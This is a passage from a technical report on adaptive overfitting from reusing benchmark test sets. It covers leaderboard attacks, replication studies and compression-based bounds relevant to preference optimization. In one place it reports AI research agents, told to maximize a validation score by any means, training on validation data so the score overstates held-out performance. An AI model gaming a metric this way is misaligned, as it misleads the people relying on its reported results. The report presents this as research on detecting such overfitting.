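2. To ask query $t$, the analyst submits a model with profile $b_t$, shifted slightly up or down in proportion to the query's answer.
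3. The shift is too small to cancel the margin, so the model is still the best under $w_t$, and the leaderboard has to report its score.
4. The analyst subtracts the known part of that score and recovers the answer.

The Ladder limits the information it reveals by reporting nothing new for most submissions, but here it must report something new for every submission. For a fixed margin of error and confidence level, the required test set size still grows only with $\log k$ if the number of criteria is fixed. Under the same conditions, it rises to order $\sqrt k$, the size required for adaptive queries in general, once the number of criteria reaches some constant times $\log k$. The $\sqrt k$ requirement remains even if the leaderboard reveals only which model is approximately best, or if the analyst fixes all the weightings in advance.

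The theorem doesn't give the constant. In a simulation with 2,000 test cases and 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria were enough for every random submission to become best under some weighting. The resulting error was more than four times that of a leaderboard with one fixed weighting. Few alignment papers report anything close to 36 criteria, so the experiments with five to ten are more relevant to them.

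### Attacks on four language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi ran their attack from the previous section on archived results from four benchmarks that cover several tasks. The attack uses random rules to choose between two models, then takes a majority vote among the better rules. For each benchmark, they picked two real models with complementary strengths. They submitted 32,768 models to each benchmark except LiveBench, which received 2,048.

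They compared two restricted kinds of feedback. Scalar feedback released a score only when a submission set a new record on the overall average. Pareto feedback released a submission's separate task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The table shows the results over 250 random splits of each benchmark into a reused part and a held-out part.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused test cases | Score gap, Pareto / scalar | False winners, Pareto / scalar |
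|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 / 3.9 points | 93% / 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 / 7.2 points | 88% / 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 / 2.0 points | 99% / 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 / 3.5 points | 100% / 61% |

The score gap is the largest difference during an attack between the best published score and the best score on held-out cases. The table gives its 90th percentile. A false winner is a final submission that ranks first among the real models on the reused cases but not on the held-out ones. The false-winner rate averaged 95% with Pareto feedback and 49% with scalar feedback. No final submission ranked first on held-out cases.

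The difference comes from how many scores each kind of feedback releases. On HELM Capabilities, Pareto feedback released the scores of about 1,018 random rules per trial on average, and scalar feedback released about two. On HELM Lite, the averages were nearly 13,000 for Pareto feedback and 0.008 for scalar feedback.

Scalar feedback still produced many false winners, partly because it accepted any improvement, however small, whereas a proper Ladder requires a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 8% for scalar feedback but only to 67% for Pareto feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but very large ones made the published scores less accurate again because they also hid real improvements.

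The attack was deliberate, but it succeeded with feedback much more limited than the full tables in a typical paper.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a version of the Ladder for several criteria. The Frontier Ladder keeps a set of released score profiles and treats each new submission as follows:

1. It finds the weighting under which the new model would improve most on the profiles in the set.
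2. It adds noise to the test of whether that improvement exceeds a threshold.
3. If the model passes, the algorithm adds noise to the model's profile and puts it in the set. Otherwise the set stays the same.
4. It answers the user's request with the best score in the set under the requested weighting.

Step 1 has to consider every allowed weighting, not just the current user's. Suppose the set contains a model with losses (0, 1), and a model with losses (1, 0) arrives while a user is asking only about the first criterion. The new model does not help that user, but if the algorithm discarded it, the next user, who cares only about the second criterion, would get an answer wrong by the full range of the scale.

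Frontier capacity limits how many profiles the algorithm can release, and the required test set grows roughly as the square root of that limit. The algorithm is not useful with only a few hundred prompts. For 805 prompts, 100 submissions, two criteria and a tolerance of 10 points, the published settings require noise with a standard deviation at least 148 times the range of a score. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether a simpler mechanism could work at realistic sizes.

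### Alignment papers with several criteria

Some alignment research explicitly aims to do well at every weighting of its objectives. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train one model whose prompt specifies the desired trade-off, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. They compare methods by their Pareto fronts, the sets of trade-offs in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, and report that their method has the best front on most of their tasks. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) also reports a superior front, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor.

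The choice of settings can depend on the criteria. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weightings worked well enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the front collapsed for humor and helpfulness. MO-ODPO, a competing method, uses grid search to tune the mix of training weightings for each task. If researchers run such searches on the evaluation prompts, a different setting can score best by chance for each pair of objectives.

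Ordinary DPO papers also use several criteria, even if they never mention a Pareto front. These may include raw win rate, length-controlled win rate, average answer length, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a safety score. Suppose 100 equally good models are evaluated one after another, and their scores vary only by chance and independently across criteria. The next table gives the expected number of models that no earlier model beats on every criterion.

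| Criteria | Models that look new when they arrive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 44 |

With four criteria, almost half of these models could look good to a researcher on at least one criterion, although none is better than the others. Each model that looks good could also become the starting point for more work.

Real criteria overlap, which reduces these numbers. The raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 are computed from the same verdicts. In the DICE experiments, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard ranked the mixing settings almost identically, so a second benchmark added practically no new winners. Mahadik and colleagues found much weaker agreement among tests with fixed answers, so those tests are more likely to have different winners.

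Real trade-offs can also make different models win on different criteria, even when luck plays no part. The highest of SimPO's three learning rates gave the best win rate, while the lowest gave much better maths scores. Either model could be the right choice, depending on what a user needs. A rule that accepted only improvements on every benchmark would exclude such choices. Fixing the benchmark weights before the search would let researchers choose the trade-off they want and still keep a single ranking.

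With three or four criteria, the theory still allows the required test set to grow only with $\log k$, so these papers are not necessarily in the $\sqrt k$ regime. But the successful attack on HELM Capabilities used only five criteria and more test cases than AlpacaEval 2 has. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. They say answering this would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the resulting gains hold on fresh samples.

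## Evidence from new test sets and from deliberate tuning on the test set

Researchers have built second test sets for a few well-known benchmarks to check whether gains hold on fresh samples. Others have deliberately tuned on the test set to see how far the score rises. Most of these studies found far less adaptive overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. However, most of their test sets were larger than AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and the models they compared often differed from each other more than two DPO variants do.

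### What a new test set can show

A single model's lower score on a new test set could come from adaptive overfitting or distribution shift, so Recht and colleagues plotted many models' new scores against their old ones. For example, three models might score 20, 25 and 30 on the old set. If they score 15, 20 and 25 on the new set, the line through the points has a slope of 1, and the new cases are probably just harder. If they score 19, 21 and 23, each 5-point gap has shrunk to 2 points, and the slope is 0.4. Overfitting predicts this pattern because the better models presumably got their higher scores through more tuning on the old test set.

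This reasoning assumes that higher-scoring models went through more tuning. If researchers tuned the old baselines just as hard, overfitting would make every score drop by a similar amount on the new test set, which would look exactly like distribution shift. The reasoning also assumes that more tuning causes more overfitting. Recht and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a roughly constant drop for any model tuned on the test set. Such a drop is quite plausible because selection bias rises quickly over the first few configurations and then levels off.

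### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 consists of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on both for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original procedures, using the same image sources and annotator instructions, and then tested published models on the new images.

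| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (oldest approach) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Every model was less accurate on the new test set than on the old one, but the rankings barely changed. Each percentage point gained on the old test set came with an average gain of 1.69 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 points for ImageNet, whereas overfitting would produce a gain of less than one point.

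A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because a model that already gets 98% right has few correct answers left to lose. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of this effect. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the two together determine the chance of a correct answer. With normally distributed difficulties,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + v.$$

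If the new images are harder by a fixed amount and vary in difficulty as much as the old ones, then $u = 1$ and every classifier falls by the same distance on this scale. The CIFAR-10 results fit this almost perfectly, since the oldest approach and the best model both fall by 0.45. Harder images alone would therefore produce a slope of about 1.7, so 1 is too lenient a standard for this benchmark, but the CIFAR-10 results also meet the stricter standard of 1.7.

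On ImageNet, AlexNet falls by 0.31 and the best model by 0.36. If both had fallen by 0.31, the best model would have scored 73.7% instead of 72.2%. Overfitting, sampling error or a wider range of difficulty could explain this 1.5-point difference, which is small compared with the best model's 26-point lead over AlexNet.

The large overall drop came mainly from how Recht and colleagues chose the images. For each ImageNet image, they asked at least ten crowdworkers whether it showed its class, then chose new images with shares of yes answers similar to those of the old ones. When they chose only the images with the highest shares, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set instead of 11.8 points lower.

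Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that a kind of selection bias had distorted the matching. With about ten workers per image, the measured shares are noisy. The new images came from an unfiltered pool with many poor examples, so an image with a high share was often a mediocre one that had scored well by chance. The original ImageNet images came from a better pool, so the same measured share usually meant a clearer picture. When the researchers measured the shares again with 40 workers per image, the old images averaged 85.2% and the supposedly matched new ones 80.7%. Correcting for this bias reduced the 11.7-point drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

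The correction also limits how large a constant drop across models could be, which can't be determined from the slope. If the correction is right, adaptive overfitting and all other remaining causes together account for about 3.6 points of the drop on ImageNet. Anyone rebuilding a chat benchmark could have the same problem if they use noisy ratings to match new prompts to old ones.

### Kaggle competitions

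Kaggle avoids the matching problem by splitting each competition's test cases at random into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores during the competition, and the private scores decide the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. A properly random split creates no distribution shift, so if heavily tuned submissions score systematically higher on the public part than on the private part, that points to adaptive overfitting.

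"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" looks most closely at 34 Kaggle competitions scored by accuracy. In the four with the most submissions, which received between 5,859 and 35,247 each, private scores rose almost one for one with public scores. Among the top 10% of submissions, public scores overstated accuracy by about one percentage point in the worst of the four competitions. The competition with the smallest public set of the four, 3,171 cases, received more than 24,000 submissions, yet its leading entries scored slightly higher on the private set than on the public one.

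A finer test did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random split would produce each submission's gap between public and private scores. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance. The excess was largest among the top 10% of submissions and smallest among each team's first submission, which is the pattern expected from overfitting. But some of these test sets had more than 100,000 cases, enough to distinguish even a trivial difference from chance.

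Five competitions had much larger average gaps. One had a faulty split, and another drew its roughly 4,000 test cases from only seven people. Of the other three, one had a public set of 90 cases, and two had private sets of 100 and 209. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these gaps as adaptive overfitting, partly because they shrank among the very best submissions. This seems right, since an unlucky split of a tiny test set shifts everyone's score. Still, the study provides little evidence about small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test cases, more than 12 times the size of AlpacaEval 2.

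### School mathematics and newer language benchmarks

The best-known new version of a language model benchmark had a less comforting result. The original, GSM8k, is a set of school mathematics problems on which nearly every developer reported scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) paid people to write 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched the new problems to GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers.

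The new problems closely matched the old ones from GSM8k. Annotators who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Given 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8k came out, did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k. Luck probably added to that figure, since it is the largest drop among many models, but nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families scored lower on the new problems. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Even the worst-affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of GSM1k right.

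Zhang and colleagues suspected contamination. If a model was trained on the test problems, it should assign their text a higher probability. This probability correlated with the size of the drop, but only at 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most overfitted models, assigned the test text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination did not fully explain the drops, and suggested that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark or chosen final checkpoints by their benchmark scores.

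Only the choice of checkpoints is adaptive overfitting, and it probably can't explain drops of this size. With 1,205 problems and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.3 points. The best of 100 equally good checkpoints with independent errors would score 3.3 points too high on average. Real checkpoints of one model have strongly correlated errors, so the inflation would be smaller.

Newer evidence makes contamination look worse. Qin, Xie and colleagues studied 20 benchmarks in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) and reported that some recent base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that their input did not contain. Giving no credit for the leaked examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. We therefore can't assume that GSM1k's reassuring results for the strongest models of 2024 hold for later ones. A leak in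 a base model distorts a comparison between DPO and SimPO less than a comparison between different models, because both methods start from the same base model.

Another response is to keep replacing the test. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) uses renewed test sets, labelled 2025a and 2026a, with tasks such as sequencing and filling gaps in text. It attributes overestimated scores to contamination and to excessive training on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes another, slower process, in which a field selects techniques that suit a popular benchmark, much as if it were reusing a validation set. New questions can't separate these causes, but researchers can measure selection alone by controlling the tuning in an experiment.

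### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fregonara and colleagues ran such an experiment in October 2026. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D (a set of one-dimensional signals), and three language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They fine-tuned pretrained models for the language tasks, so these are the closest to preference optimization. In each run they drew a training set at random, split the remaining cases evenly into a development set and a test set, and trained 30 models with random hyperparameters and seeds. They measured the gap described earlier, between the test scores of the test-set winner and the development-set winner.

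They did this 30 times for each of eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all. With development and test sets of equal size, that gap estimates adaptive overfitting. The table averages the gap over the eight architectures and also divides it by the standard error of a single test score, so that benchmarks of different sizes can be compared.

| Benchmark | Test cases | Average gap (points) | Gap in standard errors | Runs with no gap |
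|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 0.87 | 26% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.63 | 41% |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.95 | 13% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 48% |

Thirty equally good models with independent errors would give a gap of 2.04 standard errors, and the measured gaps were a quarter to a half of that. In nearly all the runs with no gap, both rules had picked the same configuration. If all 30 configurations were equally good, the two rules would agree in only one run in 30, so some configurations must have been clearly better than others. A rerun of one MNIST-1D network with 100 configurations and much larger data sets gave a similar result, with no gap in 53% of runs.

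Fregonara and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 winners on the 2,000 images from Recht and colleagues. The winners chosen on the development set averaged 86.16% and those chosen on the test set averaged 86.12%, so the benefit of tuning on the test set disappeared, as expected if it came from selection bias. Picking winners by their scores on the 2,000 images raised the average by about 0.4 points. This is over three times the gap on the larger test set, which is roughly what one would expect from the smaller set's larger standard error.

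They describe the inflation as comparable to ordinary experimental noise. In 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, the average gap was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs. This comparison rather understates the problem with tuning on the test set. Averaging over more runs reduces noise, which can raise or lower a score, but it doesn't remove the bias, which always raises it.

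Tuning every architecture on the test set barely changed the rankings. The order stayed the same on three benchmarks, one neighboring pair swapped on each of the other two, and the top architecture on each benchmark didn't change. But these rankings use averages over 30 runs, each with its own random split, whereas a typical preference optimization paper reports one run on one fixed test set. On MRPC, DeBERTa ranked first and RoBERTa second, only 0.27 points apart on average. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so in single runs with independent errors, RoBERTa would score higher about 44% of the time.

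The ranking of models can also change if they are tuned on different sets. RoBERTa tuned on the test set scored 87.13, while DeBERTa tuned on the development set scored 86.23. A paper that tuned its own method on the test set and its baseline on the development set could therefore report a win of almost a point where equal tuning would show a small loss.

Random search is a mild form of reuse, because each configuration is chosen without looking at earlier scores. Less restrained searches can overfit much more. When Bertran and colleagues gave AI research agents access to validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

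### When tuning picks a worse model

The selected model may be the best one available even if its score is inflated. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) studied the more harmful case, in which further tuning replaces a good configuration with a worse one.

Suppose DPO's default settings have a true win rate of 20%, and tuning finds a configuration with a true win rate of 25%. Tuning then selects a later configuration that scores higher on the development set by luck, although its true win rate is 23%. Overtuning is the 2 points lost. Relative overtuning divides this loss by the 5 points tuning had gained, which gives 0.4. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the default, which Schneider and colleagues call severe.

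A reanalysis of tuning runs from seven earlier studies, mostly of classifiers and regression models on tabular data, found no overtuning in about 60% of runs and severe overtuning in about 10%. These figures exclude runs in which tuning had barely improved on the first configuration. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the runs had some and over 15% had severe overtuning.

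Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 runs from one study, each with 500 configurations. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 cases as with 500. They rose with the number of configurations tried, then levelled off after a few hundred. Search methods that use earlier scores to choose the next configuration overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. This suggests that adaptive search isn't always worse than the random search in Fregonara's experiment, at least when it isn't designed to exploit the test set.

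### What carries over to 805 prompts

The standard error on AlpacaEval 2 is 1.76 points at a win rate near 50%. If the gaps, measured in standard errors, are the same for DPO configurations as for the models Fregonara and colleagues trained, tuning 30 configurations on the benchmark would inflate the best score by roughly 0.9 to 1.7 points. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the inflation would be roughly 1.2 to 2.1 points. Both ranges include the 1.4 points calculated earlier for 16 equally good configurations whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

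Inflation of that size is well below SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. But it could easily account for the 0.66-point lead over SimPO that *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports for its new method, if the researchers had tuned only that method on the benchmark.

The preserved rankings are less useful for preference optimization. On ImageNet, they show that a decade of reuse didn't create the gap between AlexNet and models that score more than 20 points higher, but they provide little evidence about two loss functions one point apart. With 805 prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between the two models' errors, the worse model would score higher about 18% of the time even if nobody had tuned anything. With independent errors, it would score higher 34% of the time.

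Fregonara and colleagues also measured one search at a time, while alignment researchers have built on one another's AlpacaEval 2 results for years. The ImageNet and Kaggle studies cover reuse by many people, but mostly on much larger test sets. GSM8k combines heavy reuse with a fairly small test set, but contamination obscures the effect of selection. All of these studies rank models by a single score, and Allouah and Duchi warn that such results may not extend to benchmarks with several criteria.

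## Why reuse often does less harm than the worst case

A majority vote over 100 sets of random guesses can gain 11 points on 805 two-way questions without learning anything. Yet when researchers deliberately tuned classifiers on their test sets, scores rose by less than two points on average. Blum and Hardt's explanation is that people react only to clear improvements, but Allouah and Duchi showed that this explanation weakens when there are several criteria. Other researchers have proposed explanations based on the models themselves, the number of possible answers, how people use feedback, and how few words it takes to describe a good training recipe. Their evidence comes mostly from classification with thousands of test cases, so it may not carry over to DPO variants tested on a few hundred prompts.

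### Similar models

If two models get different verdicts on only 8 of 805 prompts, their scores can't differ by more than one percentage point, and a test set that inflates one score will inflate the other. The union bound adds up each model's chance of error without accounting for this overlap.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured how often pairs of image classifiers are both right or both wrong on the same image. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's figures. If $A$ is the observed agreement and $A_0$ is the agreement expected from independent errors, the correlation between two equally accurate models is $(A-A_0)/(1-A_0)$.

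| Models | Average accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 published ImageNet models | 75.6% | 85% | 62% | 0.6 |
| 20 CIFAR-10 models from an automated search | 96.8% | 97.5% | 93.8% | 0.6 |

The CIFAR-10 models agree more mainly because they are more accurate. In both rows, a correlation of 0.6 would cut selection bias by a little over a third, because the bias is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\rho}$.

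Taking the 85% agreement into account improves the guarantees only slightly. By the ordinary union bound, ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to measure 257,397 models, all fixed in advance, to within 1 point at 95% confidence. The agreement quadruples that number, but the margin of error depends on the logarithm of the number of models, so for a given number of models it shrinks by only about 4%.

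Mania and colleagues get a much larger number, about 100 million models, by assuming that every model gets the easy images right and that errors on the rest are independent. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, object that this assumption is difficult to verify. The 66 real models don't quite fit it, because they all got the same 4.7% of images wrong. Mania and colleagues argue that such departures probably help, since they make the models even more alike. For adaptive searches, their theorem also requires the models that a researcher might have built, but didn't, to resemble one another, and high agreement among the models from one search can't establish that they do.

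Language models make similar mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied over 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on another (13% by chance). Agreement was higher for models with the same developer or architecture, and for more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more alike as capability rises. A less welcome finding in the same paper is that LLM judges favor models similar to themselves.

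DPO configurations should be more alike than models from different companies, because they start from one SFT model and train on the same data. But their answers are long and often randomly sampled, so even the same model can win a prompt on one run and lose it on another. At win rates near 50%, the correlation of 0.8 used in earlier examples would mean that two configurations get the same verdict on 90% of prompts. If they agree on only 80%, the correlation is 0.6, and the best of 16 equally good configurations would score 2.0 points too high on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 1.4. Both agreement figures are hypothetical, but anyone who has saved the verdicts from a hyperparameter search could calculate the real one in minutes.

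### Many possible answers

On a two-way question, learning that a guess was wrong reveals the right answer. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it leaves 999 candidates.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, worked out how much this helps. With $m$ equally likely classes, $n$ test cases and $k$ queries, no attack can overfit by more than about

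$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and as long as $k$ is below about $n/m$. An attacker therefore needs at least about $m/2$ times as many queries as with two classes. This isn't because a label contains more information, since about ten bits are enough to name one of 1,000 classes. Random guesses are rarely right when there are many classes, so their scores vary less and reveal less. The best efficient attack that Feldman and colleagues found was weaker still, with a bias of about $\sqrt{k/(nm^2)}$. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later settled how much overfitting is possible in the worst case.

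They also attacked ImageNet, starting from a model with 75.1% accuracy and making 5,200 queries. Using the model's probabilities to guide the guesses raised accuracy by 0.42 points. Concentrating on the 10,000 images where the model was least confident increased the gain to 1.44 points, and choosing only between the model's top two labels for each image increased it to 3.0. For comparison, the majority-vote formula gives a gain of about 10 points for the same number of queries on 50,000 two-way questions with no prior knowledge.

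The third attack shows why this explanation gives little reason to expect less overfitting in preference optimization. The risk depends on how many plausible answers remain on the hard cases, not on the nominal number of classes. A chat prompt has practically unlimited answers, but the judge's verdict has only two outcomes, and Allouah and Duchi's attack reduces each prompt to a choice between two existing models' answers. Someone tuning β has no such control over individual prompts, which is a good reason to expect less overfitting, though one unrelated to the number of classes.

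### Researchers who forget or stop listening

The worst-case analyst remembers and uses every score. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) models two less dangerous kinds of analyst. In the model, an analyst has a state of knowledge $h$, updates it after each answer $a$, and chooses the next query from the updated state.

A "progressive" analyst gives more weight to recent answers. If $\psi$ is the update rule, the requirement is

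$$\|\psi(h,a)-\psi(h',a)\| \le \lambda\,\|h-h'\|, \qquad \lambda<1,$$

so any difference in past knowledge shrinks by a factor of at least λ each round. At λ = 0.5, the influence of a score falls below a thousandth after ten rounds. The analyst then behaves almost exactly like one who remembers only a fixed number of recent answers, and the error after $t$ queries is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log t}{n}}, \qquad K=\frac{\log\big(1/(1-\lambda)\big)}{\log(1/\lambda)}.$$

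The factor $K$ is 1 at λ = 0.5, about 22 at 0.9 and about 460 at 0.99, so the protection depends heavily on how fast the analyst forgets. A "conservative" analyst instead settles on early impressions and reacts less and less to new scores. The error for this analyst also grows very slowly with the number of queries.

These results are theoretical. Zrnic and Hardt show that some standard algorithms, including gradient descent in various settings, fit their definitions, but they don't estimate λ for human researchers, and Arora and Zhang consider the hypothesis "ultimately untestable". Zrnic and Hardt also prove only that some algorithm can answer the queries this accurately, which doesn't establish that a benchmark's exact scores are safe.

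Preference optimization has some of both habits. Researchers still use SimPO's 2024 settings in 2026, which looks conservative. But old scores remain in published tables, and a group that picks its baseline from a two-year-old paper gives those scores full weight. I wouldn't rely much on this explanation without data on how researchers choose their next experiment.

### Short recipes

A model with billions of parameters may still come from a recipe of a few lines. If someone who has never seen the test set can rebuild the model from $b$ bits of instructions, there are at most $2^b$ models it could have been. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give, at 95% confidence,

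$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

This holds however many models the researchers tried and however they used the scores. It is hard to decide what the reader of the instructions is allowed to know already. Arora and Zhang imagine a referee who knew everything about machine learning when the test set was created, and then fell asleep. "Train with momentum 0.9" is fine, because momentum is older than ImageNet. "Use batch normalization" isn't, because that technique may have become popular because it raised ImageNet scores, so the instructions have to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

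They wrote such instructions for ResNet-152, an ImageNet model that leaves the right label out of its top five guesses 4.49% of the time. The instructions took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they encoded English and whether the referee already knew the recipe for AlexNet, an earlier model. The resulting upper bounds on the true error rate were 7.39% and 9.49%. That is a real guarantee for one of the most reused test sets in the field, but it relies on having 50,000 images. The following table applies the formula above to 805 prompts:

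| What the instructions have to specify | Bits | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 configurations in a fixed grid | 4 | ±6.3 points |
| One of 48, as in SimPO's grid | 5.6 | ±6.9 points |
| A new formula as long as batch normalization | 100 | ±21 points |
| A recipe as long as the shortest one for ResNet-152 | 426 | ±43 points |

A DPO variant is short to describe because it is just a loss and a few numbers. But for a referee who knows only what was known when the benchmark appeared, the description must also cover every practice that became common afterward, including the learning-rate ranges that later papers copied from earlier ones.

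The 100-bit margin is not absurdly pessimistic either, since the majority-vote attack gained 11 points using only 100 bits. The attacker can draw the 100 random sets in advance, so the final submission depends only on whether each set scored above or below 50%, which is one bit per set.

### Research agents with 32 tokens

Unlike a human researcher, a language model can easily be started with no memory of an experiment. Bertran and colleagues used this in June 2026 to test the description-length idea directly. Their agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus that could write and run code.

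1. An explorer agent improved a training script over up to several hundred rounds, seeing its validation score each time.
2. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent summarized the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, received only that summary and the training data, and trained a model.
4. The researchers compared the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

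The eight tasks were predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, two image classification benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), generating images, modeling text, and training a reward model. The reward model task is the closest to preference optimization. Its training set had 160,000 pairs of answers with human preference labels, and its validation and held-out sets had 5,000 pairs each.

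The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close together on every task. With 32-token summaries, the reproducers matched the explorers at 38 of 41 checkpoints, including all four for the reward model. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and 64-token summaries gave the same counts. One language-modeling strategy, with about 30 non-default choices, could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8. When Bertran and colleagues left the summary blank on six of the tasks, the reproducers did only about as well as the explorers' first attempts, so the summaries were giving them useful information.

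However, the standard for a match was loose. A reproducer passed if its score was within 5% (relative) of the explorer's. The explorer's first reward model had a held-out loss of 0.672, so a model that gave both responses in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred would have passed with a loss of 0.693. For a DPO model with a 40% win rate, the 5% margin would be 2 percentage points, which is more than the improvement many papers claim.

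A 32-token limit doesn't give a useful guarantee either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound would be about ±20 points for 5,000 items and ±49 for 805. Bertran and colleagues say the bound is loose because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely, even though the agents write in a narrow technical shorthand. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.

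A less obvious problem is that Claude was trained long after ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were released, so its general knowledge includes techniques that became popular through those benchmarks. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that Claude could also have memorized validation data. They argue against this because the explorers needed many rounds to improve and very short summaries failed, but they say only newly collected data would address the concern more directly.

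Bertran and colleagues also checked that compression fails when an explorer has overfitted. They used the runs mentioned in the previous section, in which explorers with access to the validation data trained on it and overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints. For some tasks, they had made overfitting easier by shrinking the validation set, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or by adding wrong labels. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at all 38 overfitted checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. Failure to match therefore detected overfitting with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

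This is strong evidence that compression detects agents that train on the test set, which this report calls contamination. But the experiment doesn't show that compression would detect a learning rate someone chose because it happened to suit 805 prompts.

### A bound for yes-or-no feedback

In their other experiment, on the same eight tasks, Bertran and colleagues told explorers only whether each new model was the best so far. Explorers given exact scores did no better on held-out data in any task, perhaps because the agents were choosing between very different strategies.

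One-bit feedback also gives a much better guarantee. Suppose the explorer may make at most $T$ queries and must stop after $K$ improvements, with both limits fixed in advance.

1. Fix the training data and all random seeds. The explorer's next model then depends only on the yes-or-no answers so far.
2. The first answer is always yes, because there is nothing to beat. The model that makes the $j$-th improvement therefore depends only on where the other $j-1$ improvements fell among the remaining $T-1$ queries. There are at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ possibilities.
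3. Each possibility leads to one particular model, which anyone could have built without the validation set by feeding the explorer those answers. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each, with a chance of at most $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$ that its score is off by more than $\varepsilon$.
4. Divide the allowed failure probability $\delta$ equally among the $K$ improvements, and apply the union bound to the possibilities for each.

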